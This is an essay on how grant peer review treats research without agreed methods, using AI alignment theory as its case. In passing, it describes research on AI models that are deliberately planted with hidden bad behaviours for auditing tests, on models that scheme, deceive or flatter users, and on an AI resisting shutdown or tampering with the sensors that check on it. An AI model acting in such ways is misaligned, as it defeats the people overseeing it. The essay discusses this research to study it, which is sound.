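# How public grant review treats research that has no accepted methods or benchmarks, and what this means for AI alignment theory

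## Research that has no agreed methods or measures of success

Governments fund much of the world's basic research, and most of their agencies choose projects by peer review, in which experts in a subject judge other researchers' proposals. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science and engineering, calls its version merit review. Peer review works best when the experts share enough common ground to recognize a good plan. That common ground is missing in pre-paradigmatic fields, where researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods or what would count as a solution.

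AI alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what it would take for an AI system to reliably do what its designers intend. It currently has no standard experiments and few agreed tests. Researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how people fund, do and judge research, have gathered evidence on how reviewers treat unusual proposals and on several alternatives to panel review. Some of these alternatives may suit early alignment theory better.

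### What a paradigm supplies

The idea comes from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm in his sense is a specific past scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Franklin's work on electricity. It must be impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve.

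Researchers trained on the same scientific achievement share a set of problems that they can assume have solutions. Kuhn compared these to jigsaw puzzles. Pieces mixed at random from two boxes are not a real puzzle, because they may have no solution and so don't test anyone's skill. Researchers also share methods and rules for judging whether a method has worked. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must show from accepted optical theory that its readings are wavelengths; otherwise, his colleagues may well conclude that he has measured nothing. Shared training also includes model solutions. Students learn what "force" and "mass" mean mostly by working through solved problems. Kuhn thought this training mattered more than explicit rules, since scientists can agree that Newton solved a problem while disagreeing about what made it a solution. Finally, researchers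 share a standard of success so firm that when a project misses its expected result, colleagues usually blame the researcher rather than nature.

Research can continue without agreed methods or measures of success. Before Newton, each author on optics had to build the subject again from its foundations, chose fairly freely which observations to explain, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain light. Researchers in such a field also overlook important facts, because they have no theory to sort them by. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical, though it was caused by electrical repulsion.

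When a field has no agreed methods, its researchers often argue about proper methods and standards. According to Kuhn, these arguments mostly harden the division into schools. Each school more or less meets its own criteria and falls short of some of its opponents'. If a grant panel includes reviewers from several schools, a low score may mean that the plan is bad, or only that the applicant and the reviewer belong to different schools. Program staff cannot tell which from the score.

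In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised his view to say that the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms too. As the field matures, it gains a kind of paradigm that identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to solving them and guarantees that a really clever researcher will succeed. He also stressed that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all worked with Dalton's rules about the proportions in which substances combine, while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn's point about groups is relevant to alignment because quite different groups work under that name.

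### Risky, novel, interdisciplinary and young research

"Pre-paradigmatic" is not a synonym for any of the several terms funding agencies use for unusual research, though it is easily mistaken for one. Kuhn's own history of science has a counterexample to each supposed match.

The outcome of risky research is uncertain, but the measure of success can still be clear. In the first half of the eighteenth century, scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some of them proposed changing the law of gravity at small distances. In 1750 one of them succeeded in deriving it. A patron who paid for this work in 1740 could not have known whether it would succeed, but everybody knew that the calculated motion had to match the observed motion.

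Novel research turns up something new, and existing methods may be quite enough to deal with it. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers saw a star where Uranus must have been. William Herschel, with a better telescope, then noticed that it had a disk, and announced a comet. Months later, after attempts to fit a comet's orbit had failed, Anders Lexell suggested that the orbit was a planet's. (Kuhn told the story to show how astronomers came to see a familiar object differently. Still, they settled the matter by fitting an orbit to positions, which they all knew how to do.)

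Interdisciplinary work can follow established standards. Kuhn gives biochemistry as his example of a field that arose from mature specialties, and its founders therefore brought working methods with them.

A field's age does not determine whether it has a paradigm. Electricity had one as soon as most electricians accepted Franklin's theory. They remained divided over Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that there were two electrical fluids rather than one, but they quickly concluded that no experiment could distinguish between the two versions and continued to use both. Optics had no paradigm from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, because there was no generally accepted view of what light was.

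A reviewer can at least guess whether a plan to compute the moon's motion will succeed, but a reviewer of an optics plan in 1650 would first have had to decide what counted as success.

### What alignment theorists study

Engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behavior line by line, so nobody can learn a system's aims by reading its code. Theorists ask what anyone could know about such systems in general. One question is when a trained system has a goal rather than a set of habits that happened to score well in training. Another is whether a highly capable system could be corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it or switch it off even where its goal gives it a reason to resist. A third is what would prove, if a system can rewrite itself, that the new version still pursues the same ends.

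Much of this work is called agent foundations. Altair, who works in the field, describes his research in *Agent foundations* (2025). He wants to understand powerful artificial agents, which he expects to exist one day, but he spends his time reading mathematics, pacing about, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He can't think of an experiment that would help. These agents do not exist yet, and he believes that current models do not show the phenomenon he wants to study. He is also unsure which mathematical objects to study. He compares his work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in the 1930s without running into questions that an experiment would have resolved.

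One reader of Altair replied that humans and current language models are both available for testing, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to hold for the first really powerful systems. This reader also suggested that computation may be a lucky exception, since nobody has managed to formalize many other intuitive ideas. Another reader answered that information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity also began in thought alone. The first reader agreed, but said they lasted because experimenters later checked them. Neither side's examples settle much, because both sides chose them knowing how each case had turned out.

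### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

Some people in AI alignment think the field has no agreed methods or measures of success, and have stopped expecting that to change. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth called his old hope for a paradigm "basically dead" because he thinks most researchers have drifted toward easy problems.

Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, also starts from the lack of an agreed measure of success in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), but is more hopeful. Marks compares alignment with the design of model architectures, where researchers try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and all accept a lower number as progress. Marks argues that alignment researchers have no such number, so they cannot tell which lines of work deserve more investment, and they defer to a small group of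 prominent people who disagree with one another. A finished project gets only about one bit of feedback, based on how well others receive the paper. A grant panel drawn from the field would have the same problems.

Marks's remedy covers one part of the field, alignment auditing, in which researchers search a model for hidden faults. He would have them build tools, give the tools to an AI auditing agent, and count how often the agent succeeds on a standard set of test models. In August 2025 he knew of only one high-quality test for open-ended audits. Six months later Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, released 56 language models in which they had planted 14 kinds of bad behavior, such as secret geopolitical loyalties (*AuditBench*, 2026). Asking the models directly does not reveal the behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and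 Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as measured by existing public benchmarks. The strongest methods brought significant reductions across ten kinds of failure. Tasks like these, which researchers can give to a machine along with a way to score the results, are close to what Kuhn meant by puzzles.

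Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, called a science that measures progress by rising numbers a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science brings new concepts, which nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones. Marks answered that people with a real insight can prove it by solving a problem that nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by building a bomb. He granted that a change of paradigm might change which problems matter. Ngo replied that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict what it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology natural selection would explain, for example, was about as hard as thinking of natural selection. This last point seems right, and it is a bigger problem for grant applicants than for researchers with finished work, because applicants have to name the problems before they have the theory.

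Much of the disagreement eases if we follow Kuhn and look at groups of researchers instead of the whole field. Auditors now share test cases and a score even though they disagree about what alignment is, much as Dalton's successors disagreed about atoms. A known weakness of the score is that it counts faults researchers planted, and Marks himself worries about tools that work well on planted faults and worse on natural ones. Theorists of agency are much further from having shared test cases and a score. *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, by the pseudonymous Fernand0, offers thoughts on what the subject could be "if it turns out to be something".

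Some researchers argue against hurrying toward a single paradigm. Alignment is a practical problem, and researchers who copy the natural sciences may give too little weight to usefulness, or fix the terms of the problem before anyone understands it. Those who hold this view would separate the question of what future AI systems will be like from the question of what good behavior would mean, and would pursue several candidate paradigms for each. This scheme is arguably a modest paradigm itself, but the worry still applies to funders. An agency that rewards whichever school of thought first produces a tidy list of problems could entrench the wrong list.

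Technical AI safety has many competing schools. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of work into about 70 research agendas, with about 800 links to papers and posts, up from about 300 the year before. Nine of the agendas are classed as theory. The review has staffing estimates for eight of these, none above ten full-time researchers, compared with more than 500 for the everyday work of adjusting models through training.

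Alignment theory's research agendas have different starting points, which is better evidence of disagreement than the number of agendas, since mature sciences also have many lines of work. One group of theorists assumes that later AI will run on a different computational basis, so today's methods for looking inside neural networks will not carry over. Another wants a new mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and machines. A third studies present-day networks and has a definite target, which is to predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by sampling them. That target gives the third group a measure of success, but the other groups do not share it.

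These counts are rough. The compilers at Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so the counts probably understate this kind of early theory. A reader also found one entry that listed three real works under invented titles.

### Three invented proposals

An applicant for an NSF grant, usually a university researcher, submits a written plan and a budget. A program officer, the NSF staff member in charge of the area, picks outside reviewers, who grade the plan in writing against published criteria. The reviewers often also meet as a panel to discuss a batch of proposals and sort them by merit. The panel only advises the program officer, who weighs its advice, considers what else the program is funding and how much money is left, and recommends an award or a refusal to a more senior official.

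To compare this procedure with its rivals, it helps to send the same three proposals through each of them. All three are inventions.

The applicant for proposal A wants to define what it means for a trained system to have a goal. The work is sound, although it has no dataset or score. It could fail if someone produced a system that fits the definition but plainly has no goal, or if the definition implied nothing about how a system will behave. Reviewers could still disagree about the proposal in good faith. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how researchers in economics, biology, cybernetics and other fields model agents. It treats talk of agency as a modeling strategy that people choose because it predicts well, rather than looking for a property inside the agent. A reviewer who agrees with this view might think A's question is badly posed.

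In proposal B, the applicant promises to halve a model's rate of sycophancy on an existing public benchmark within a year. Any reviewer can look up the current rate, judge whether the method is plausible, and check the result afterwards.

Proposal C reads like Proposal A. Its author writes fluently about goals, agency and abstraction and promises a unifying framework. But the author makes no claim that could be proved wrong, and so could declare success in the final report whatever happened during the grant.

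An agency makes a false rejection if it refuses A, which deserves funding, and a false award if it funds C, which does not. B is included for comparison, since almost any sensible procedure can handle it. A design succeeds if an agency using it would fund A at a tolerable rate without also funding C.

The tolerable error rate depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false award wastes the grant money and causes the agency some embarrassment when the project reports no results. After a false rejection, the agency loses whatever the work would have found and never receives a report showing what it missed.

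The results also depend on the mix of applications. Suppose an agency receives 10 proposals like A and 40 like C, all asking for the same sum, and funds 30 percent of the As and 10 percent of the Cs. These numbers, like the proposals, are invented. The reviewers are three times as likely to back an A as a C, which is respectable for a field like this one, but the agency still funds three good proposals and four empty ones. If it drew lots among all fifty instead, about four in five grants would go to Cs.

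## What panel review asks of a proposal, and what can answer without a benchmark

NSF asks the same questions about proposal A as it does about a chemistry proposal. Most of them suit a field without settled methods well enough, but it is awkward to ask how anyone will know whether the work has succeeded.

### What NSF asks

Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on two criteria: intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. A proposal needs both. In NSF's *Chapter III*, the part of the agency's proposal guide that covers review, reviewers find five things to consider under each criterion:

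1. what the work could do for knowledge, within its own field or across fields, and for society;
2. how far it explores creative, original or potentially transformative ideas;
3. whether the plan is well reasoned and well organized, has a sound rationale and includes "a mechanism to assess success";
4. how well qualified the applicants are;
5. whether they have the resources they need.

This wording has lasted. None of the sixteen revisions in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) changes the criteria, and the University of Utah's page for applicants, *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities*, still lists the question about assessing success. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's review policy, recommended keeping both criteria, refining their definitions and renaming broader impacts "Societal Benefits". NSF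 is replacing the whole guide, and a second round of public comment on the new draft closed on November 27, 2026. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanks NSF for reaffirming its established review process in that draft.

The program officer normally finds at least three outside reviewers for a proposal, although since December 2025 only two reviews have been required. Each reviewer gives a rating and written comments, and according to NSF's *FAQ* on transformative research, the comments are more informative than the rating.

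The officer still has discretion after the reviews are in. A proposal that every reviewer rates "excellent" can be declined, and an officer may recommend one that the panel did not rank near the top. NSF lets officers consider whether a grant would add a different approach to an important question, or build capacity in a new and promising area. Either reason could apply to A. But the officer has to defend the recommendation to a division director, which will be easier if at least one reviewer has explained what A might achieve.

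### Proposals A, B and C before the panel

B's author answers the question about success in one sentence that names the benchmark and the promised drop. The panel may find the project a little dull, but its members will all be discussing the same thing.

A and C both look original, both need few resources beyond salaries, and their authors may have similar degrees. But reviewers need a shared view of what the field already knows and what it lacks to judge how much either proposal could add to knowledge "within its own field". A reviewer who thinks that goals are only a convenient way of describing a system will see little to gain from A's definition, and may also doubt that the plan has a sound rationale, since the rationale assumes that there is something to define.

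However, NSF's "mechanism to assess success" can be anything that would let people tell success from failure, and it need not be a number. A's author can name the two ways in which the definition could fail, and a patient reviewer could accept that. C's author can promise three papers, a workshop and a survey of interested colleagues in the same space.

NSF now asks for something close to C's answer in one large materials research program, under which it expects to make 200 to 300 awards. *MPS Materials Research Programs (MPS Materials)* (2026) requires applicants to show how they will advance at least one of several "measures of success", which include publications, data sets, new techniques and students trained. Grant holders report on these measures every year. NSF also says in the call that it particularly wants projects that challenge prevailing paradigms. Counting outputs probably does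 little harm in materials science, where other researchers can test whether a new alloy has the claimed strength. In alignment theory, C would do as well as A on these measures, and possibly better, because researchers can write papers faster when nothing in them can turn out to be wrong.

In the National Science Board's survey, 96 percent of the NSF staff who responded said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, against 53 percent for broader impacts. The 96 percent figure covers all of NSF's fields, and two people can both find a criterion clear yet reach opposite conclusions when they apply it to A.

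### Scores and crowded panels at NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund most public medical research in the United States. NIH would be an odd place to send a proposal on alignment theory, but it relies on scores more openly than NSF does, and its recent notices show how a heavy load of applications affects panel review.

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the normal procedure. At least three members of a review group each read an application closely, write a critique and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The group generally discusses only the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores. After the discussion, every voting member, including those not assigned the application, enters a score, and NIH averages these scores to get the final one.

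A would have its best chance in the discussion. A reviewer who understood the proposal could tell the others that it lacks a benchmark because of its subject, not because of an oversight, and a doubter could ask what would count as failure. The discussion is also where someone would be most likely to notice that nothing in C's plan could fail.

NIH review groups now discuss fewer of the applications they receive. In *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), a September notice, the agency reported more than 35,000 applications for a single round, before the small-business deadlines. The previous record, from the May round, was 33,640. Most groups will therefore discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications. The middle third are labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still receive funding. NIH introduced these measures to clear the backlog after a lapse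 in government funding in late 2025, and has kept them because of the volume of applications.

An application like A, which one assigned reviewer admires and another thinks confused, could easily land in that middle third. It would stay eligible, but the committee would not have discussed it. Instead of paragraphs summarizing a discussion, NIH staff would get the three written critiques, a list of the main points behind the scores, and a sentence on how far the committee agreed. That sentence can warn staff that reviewers disagreed about an application with a middling result, but staff would have to work out from the critiques what the disagreement was about.

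NIH has also proposed to stop reporting final scores. Staff and applicants would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or not discussed. NIH would assign the category from the reviewers' average score, which would stay hidden. One of its reasons is that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability", so small differences between them mean little. Comments closed on October 13, 2026. The proposal would give more weight to staff judgment and written critiques, as at NSF, but would not change how reviewers arrive at their scores.

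### Proofs, now that proofs are cheap

A proof is the closest thing a theorist has to a benchmark score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp ones, where experts can verify success and reliably agree about it, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether a result is good. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a paper implies is a fuzzy one.

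Proofs have also become much easier to get. By late 2026 AI systems were settling mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking programs can check a formal proof line by line without a human referee. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, cites the example of a refuted conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A panel therefore has less reason than before to doubt that A's author can prove the promised theorems, but it still has to ask whether they are worth proving.

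Suppose A's author proposes that a system has a goal if its behavior maximizes some scoring rule over histories, where a history is everything the system observes and does. Any system that follows fixed rules then has a goal, because a scoring rule can give 1 to every history in which the system acts as those rules dictate and 0 to all others. The system always scores 1, which is the maximum. This proof is correct, but it works equally well for a chess program, a thermostat and a brick, and it doesn't help predict what any of them will do.

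A competent author would anticipate this and add a condition, perhaps that the scoring rule must be much simpler than a full description of the system's behavior. The author would then have to choose how much simpler, and in what language to measure the description. Different choices lead to different theorems, all of them provable, and no proof can establish which choice captures what people mean by a goal. C's author could now fill a final report with checked theorems of this sort without the mathematical skill it would have taken a few years ago.

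Resolution nonetheless expects a great deal from proofs. Its founders plan to have AI systems do much of their research, and argue that theory offers better ways to tell which lines of that research are promising. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and they would still value an argument somewhat short of a proof well above any single experiment. Part of their reasoning is that theory and experiment are different kinds of check, so a group that alternates between them can screen out more false progress than a group that uses only one.

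They qualify this considerably. Their theorems will be about toy versions of the problem, so an experiment could always add confidence to a formal proof, and they suspect that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. One of their examples is debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. A theorist might prove that all the stable outcomes of the game are safe, but the method would still be useless if practical training never reached them.

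Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect less from such filters. Their paper came out before Resolution's announcement, and two of its authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. Alignment research contains many of these, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. If AI systems learn to do research from human approval, their remaining mistakes will be the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A filter for bad proofs would not catch these mistakes. The paper also lists dividing resources between research directions, as grant panels do, among the hard-to-supervise tasks.

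A proof gives a funder good evidence that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It can be strong evidence for A once the panel has accepted A's definitions, but it is weak evidence before that.

### Definitions, obstacles and predictions

Adoption by other researchers suggests that they find a definition useful, which is most of what one wants from a definition. But adoption comes years after a panel's funding decision, and whole fields have adopted bad ideas. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly traveled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

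Agreement between definitions that people reached separately is better evidence than popularity. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in quite different ways, and Turing proved that the same functions are computable under both definitions. A's author could promise a similar test within the grant, by taking two existing accounts of goals, say from economics and biology, and checking whether the new definition agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. The two accounts could share a mistake, but failing the test would immediately cast serious doubt on the new definition.

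An impossibility result, or a clearly described obstacle, can be worth funding even when the original plan fails. Although the theorem about the brick can't support a definition of goals, it is quite useful as an obstacle because it rules out every definition that requires only that some scoring rule exist, so others can stop trying that approach. Resolution intends to look for theoretical and empirical obstacles as well as solutions, partly so that it can warn people if alignment proves difficult. The assumptions are again the weak point. An impossibility proof applies to the problem as the author has stated it and may not hold for a slightly different statement, so reviewers need to ask whether anybody actually wanted to use the approach it rules out.

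A theory that makes predictions can be tested on real systems. A's author might predict that systems which meet the definition will keep steering toward the same outcome when their surroundings change, while systems that only have well-trained habits will not. An experimenter could test that on small models after the grant ends. Such a prediction would answer the complaint that agent theory explains nothing about the agents we already have. C's author can't offer one without turning C into a different proposal.

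A successful prediction does not establish how more powerful systems will behave. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it does harm, so they test stand-ins, such as weaker models or evaluations of honesty, and then have to judge how relevant the results are. Several successes may also provide less evidence than they seem to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten studies that each suggest a new system is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how language models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason. A panel looking at five confirmed predictions from one school of alignment theory should ask how many assumptions they share.

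### Stopping conditions, track records and expert opinion

Applicants can also say in advance what would make them stop. A's plan could include its two failure conditions. If, after a year, every version of the definition still includes the brick, or the versions that exclude it imply nothing about behavior, the author will stop and write up why. Of the substitutes for a benchmark, this one best separates A from C at review, because C's author has to invent a failure condition for a project that had none.

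An applicant can name a stopping condition that will never be met. "We will stop if no unifying framework proves possible" sounds strict but commits nobody to anything. Reviewers would have to ask for a condition that an outsider could check and that has a fair chance of being met. Applicants have a reason to avoid such conditions, since admitting a good chance of failure makes them look weak beside a confident rival. NSF tries to reassure applicants in its FAQ. It says it expects that even high-quality risky research may not succeed at first, and that a failure will not jeopardize later funding. But it also asks reviewers to comment on the quality of an applicant's past work, so how far the reassurance holds depends on whether those reviewers can recognize good work that failed.

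An applicant's record is easier to check. Earlier theorems, or definitions that other people use, show that the applicant can do this sort of work, and reviewers can assess them without predicting future results. Few people in a young field have such a record, so reviewers fall back on degrees and employers. John Wentworth, who wrote *The Field of AI Alignment*, thinks the hard problems need roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says that skill matters, not the degree, but a panel with fifty applications and one afternoon will mostly judge applicants by their degrees.

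That leaves the opinion of an expert who has read the proposal and thinks the idea is good. Resolution openly relies on such opinions. Its founders call the judgment behind them research taste, the knowledge of which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and say that people acquire it through long experience and intensive mentoring. They believe that AI systems don't yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. If they are right, an expert may notice something about A that no written criterion would capture.

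An expert can also be confidently wrong, and several experts with the same training can be wrong in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues raise this worry about safety assessments, and it applies with less force to grant panels. One bad assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. A panel that wrongly funds C wastes one grant, and in most sciences, as they accept, later work tends to correct errors of judgment. But while C will eventually produce a final report that others can check, a rejected A leaves later researchers nothing to check, so experts who are wrong about A may stay wrong for a long time.

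### Do researchers and funders drift toward easy problems?

All these substitutes take more effort to read than a benchmark score. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that this difference is enough to push a whole field toward the wrong problems. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because he can see there.

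He illustrates the argument with two invented newcomers. Alice spends some months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where humans can't check. She comes to understand why it is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate and has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders continue to pay him. Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

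1. It is very hard to measure how much a piece of research helps with the problems that matter most, and easy to see whether it has produced something.
2. Easy problems produce something within months, and hard ones usually don't.
3. Researchers stay where they feel they are making progress, and funders renew the grants of people with results.
4. So most of the field ends up on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

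The first two steps are hard to dispute for a field in this state. The third is plausible, but Wentworth supports it with the example of Alice and Bob, not with any record of what funders did. He would predict theory's small share of the field in Arb Research's estimates, but other causes would produce the same result. Resolution also complains that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and blames the urgency of work on current systems. People who choose a problem because it is urgent are not doing what Bob did, even if they end up doing similar work.

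The conclusion is also milder than the essay's tone. Wentworth notes that the easy problems could be the right ones under this model. He believes they aren't, but he assumes this and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The four steps support a warning to funders that the presence of many productive researchers on a topic is poor evidence that the topic matters. The warning would hold even if Bob's work on debate turned out to be exactly what was needed.

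Alice's case is more interesting for a funder than Bob's. Wentworth agrees that she was right to stop, and says that funders who cut off somebody in her position would be correct that she had no results. The waste is that she learned why the problem is hard and, under ordinary reporting, that knowledge is lost when she leaves, not that her grant ended. If her plan had included a stopping condition and a written account of the obstacle, she would have had something to show after the same few months, and the second step of the argument would be less true. Somebody would have to read the account carefully, though, because it is easy to report "we found it very difficult" without having learned why.

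Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which he calls flinching away. Carol, another invented character, is working on Alice's problem when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this by saying that she is making a simplifying assumption, that a partial solution will help a little, or that near-term AI systems will deal with the rest.

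This part is much harder to test. Wentworth says that people who flinch will always find another justification when argued out of the last one, so nothing Carol could say would count in her favor. Yet much good theory begins with simplifying assumptions, including the toy theorems that Resolution plans to prove. Wentworth thinks physicists tend to see ways into the problem where Carol sees none, and he mentions people at a theory conference who were making progress and whom the field was not driving out. He is relying on his own expert judgment of who can make progress, and a reviewer with a different idea of the hard part would pick different people.

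A panel can't tell whether Carol flinched. But if she applied for money to study the simplified problem, the panel could ask which assumption she would drop next and what she expects to stop working when she does.

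## Evidence on whether reviewers penalize novel and risky proposals

Scientists often complain that review panels punish unusual ideas. The complaint contains three claims: that reviewers give novel or risky work lower scores, that they are wrong to do so, and that they do the same in fields with no agreed methods. Most of the research tests only whether the scores are lower. The research also comes mostly from medicine, where professional indexers tag papers with standard keywords, so a computer can compare a new proposal with millions of older papers.

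### An experiment at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on a disease of the hormone system and received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members as reviewers, deliberately including some who had never published on the disease. Each reviewer worked alone and scored a random batch of 15 anonymized proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores in total.

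To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the Medical Subject Headings, a fixed vocabulary of about 26,000 terms that indexers use for medical papers. The average proposal had about twelve terms, and twelve terms form 66 pairs. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical research. The share was zero for about a tenth of proposals, and the highest was 47 percent.

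Reviewers' scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, then fell among the most novel fifth. A straight line through all the scores drops by 2.67 points between the least and the most novel proposal, which is about one standard deviation of the scores. Most of that drop comes from the most novel fifth, so the line is misleading about the proposals in the middle. A 2012 draft of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, described the penalty as uniform and put it at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places in a ranking of 150. The published version no longer describes the penalty as uniform, but at least one later study quotes the draft.

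The reviewers probably knew that novelty was welcome, because the organizers had openly encouraged "out of the box" ideas. They may have marked novel proposals down because they knew too little about the subject, or because they were protecting their own field. The team tested both explanations by comparing the keywords on each reviewer's own papers with those on the proposal. Reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject gave the lowest scores, about one point below those of the most distant reviewers. Since the team had assigned reviewers at random, this difference must come from the reviewers' expertise and not from which proposals they got.

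But expertise made no significant difference to the penalty for novelty. Experts should have been kinder to novel proposals than outsiders were if the cause was ignorance, and especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work if they were protecting it. (Tartari and Kolympiris, in *Peer review for science funding*, present the experiment as evidence of self-serving bias, an explanation that Boudreau and colleagues considered and rejected.) The team's own explanation is that experts misread new ideas because they interpret them through habits of thought formed on older ones. They reached it partly by ruling out alternatives. For instance, the reviewers had also rated each proposal's feasibility, and doubts about feasibility accounted for only a minority of the penalty.

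The random assignment does not isolate the effect of novelty, because nobody can make a proposal more novel and leave the rest of it unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues had to compare different proposals and adjust for subject, length, number of references and the author's record. They had records for only some applicants, all from the university itself, which left 689 scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth would be about ten. They also concede that highly novel ideas may be worse on average.

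### Swiss, Danish and other European funders

*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) studied all 255 applications made from 2008 to 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss program for teams attempting breakthrough research. It measured the novelty of the applicants, not their proposals. A scientist counted as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair within five years.

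Applications with a novel lead applicant scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale. Their chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower, after adjusting for seniority, publications, earlier grants, the sum requested and many other factors. Teams with only a few novel scientists were not penalized. The penalty was clear only when novel scientists made up more than two-thirds of the team.

Only about 35 of the 255 applications had a novel lead applicant. About 10 of those won funding, or 29 percent, against 47 percent of the rest. The adjustments raise the gap from about 19 points to 31, which is a large difference to infer from so few applications. The reviewers also knew who the applicants were, and a scientist who had published a novel paper may have submitted an ordinary proposal. The Swiss funder still seems to have taken the finding seriously. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin later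 reported that the funder had made Sinergia's demand for novelty more explicit to both applicants and reviewers.

A much larger set of applications shows no penalty at all. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, obtained 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, including the rejected ones. About 11,500 of them had reference lists, and the team used these to judge how unusually each application combined earlier work. Novelty had no significant relation to funding. The team takes this as support for the view that funders select conventional ideas, which is an odd reading, since the novel applications did about as well as the others. It would disappoint a funder who hoped to favor novelty, but it is not a penalty. (An average of this kind could still hide a rise followed by a fall,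 as in the medical school.)

Peng and colleagues mainly studied promotional language, using a list of 139 words such as "unique" and "revolutionary". Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46 percent higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's record and the proposal's length and style. Proposals that used more of these words were also more novel by the team's measure, and those that were funded led to papers in more prominent journals, so the words may carry some information. The finding still matters for proposal C, because its author can add such words without changing the research.

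Status also seems to matter. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes earlier work which found that competitively funded projects were more novel than other projects on average, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, competitively funded projects were less novel. The same review cites evidence that the European Research Council, which funds research across the sciences and humanities, penalizes risky applicants when choosing whom to fund. Some of the early-career applicants it rejected then did less risky research. If this happens widely, panel scores will miss part of the penalty's effect, because people stop submitting risky proposals. There was no sign of this in Switzerland, where novel scientists were slightly more likely than others to apply.

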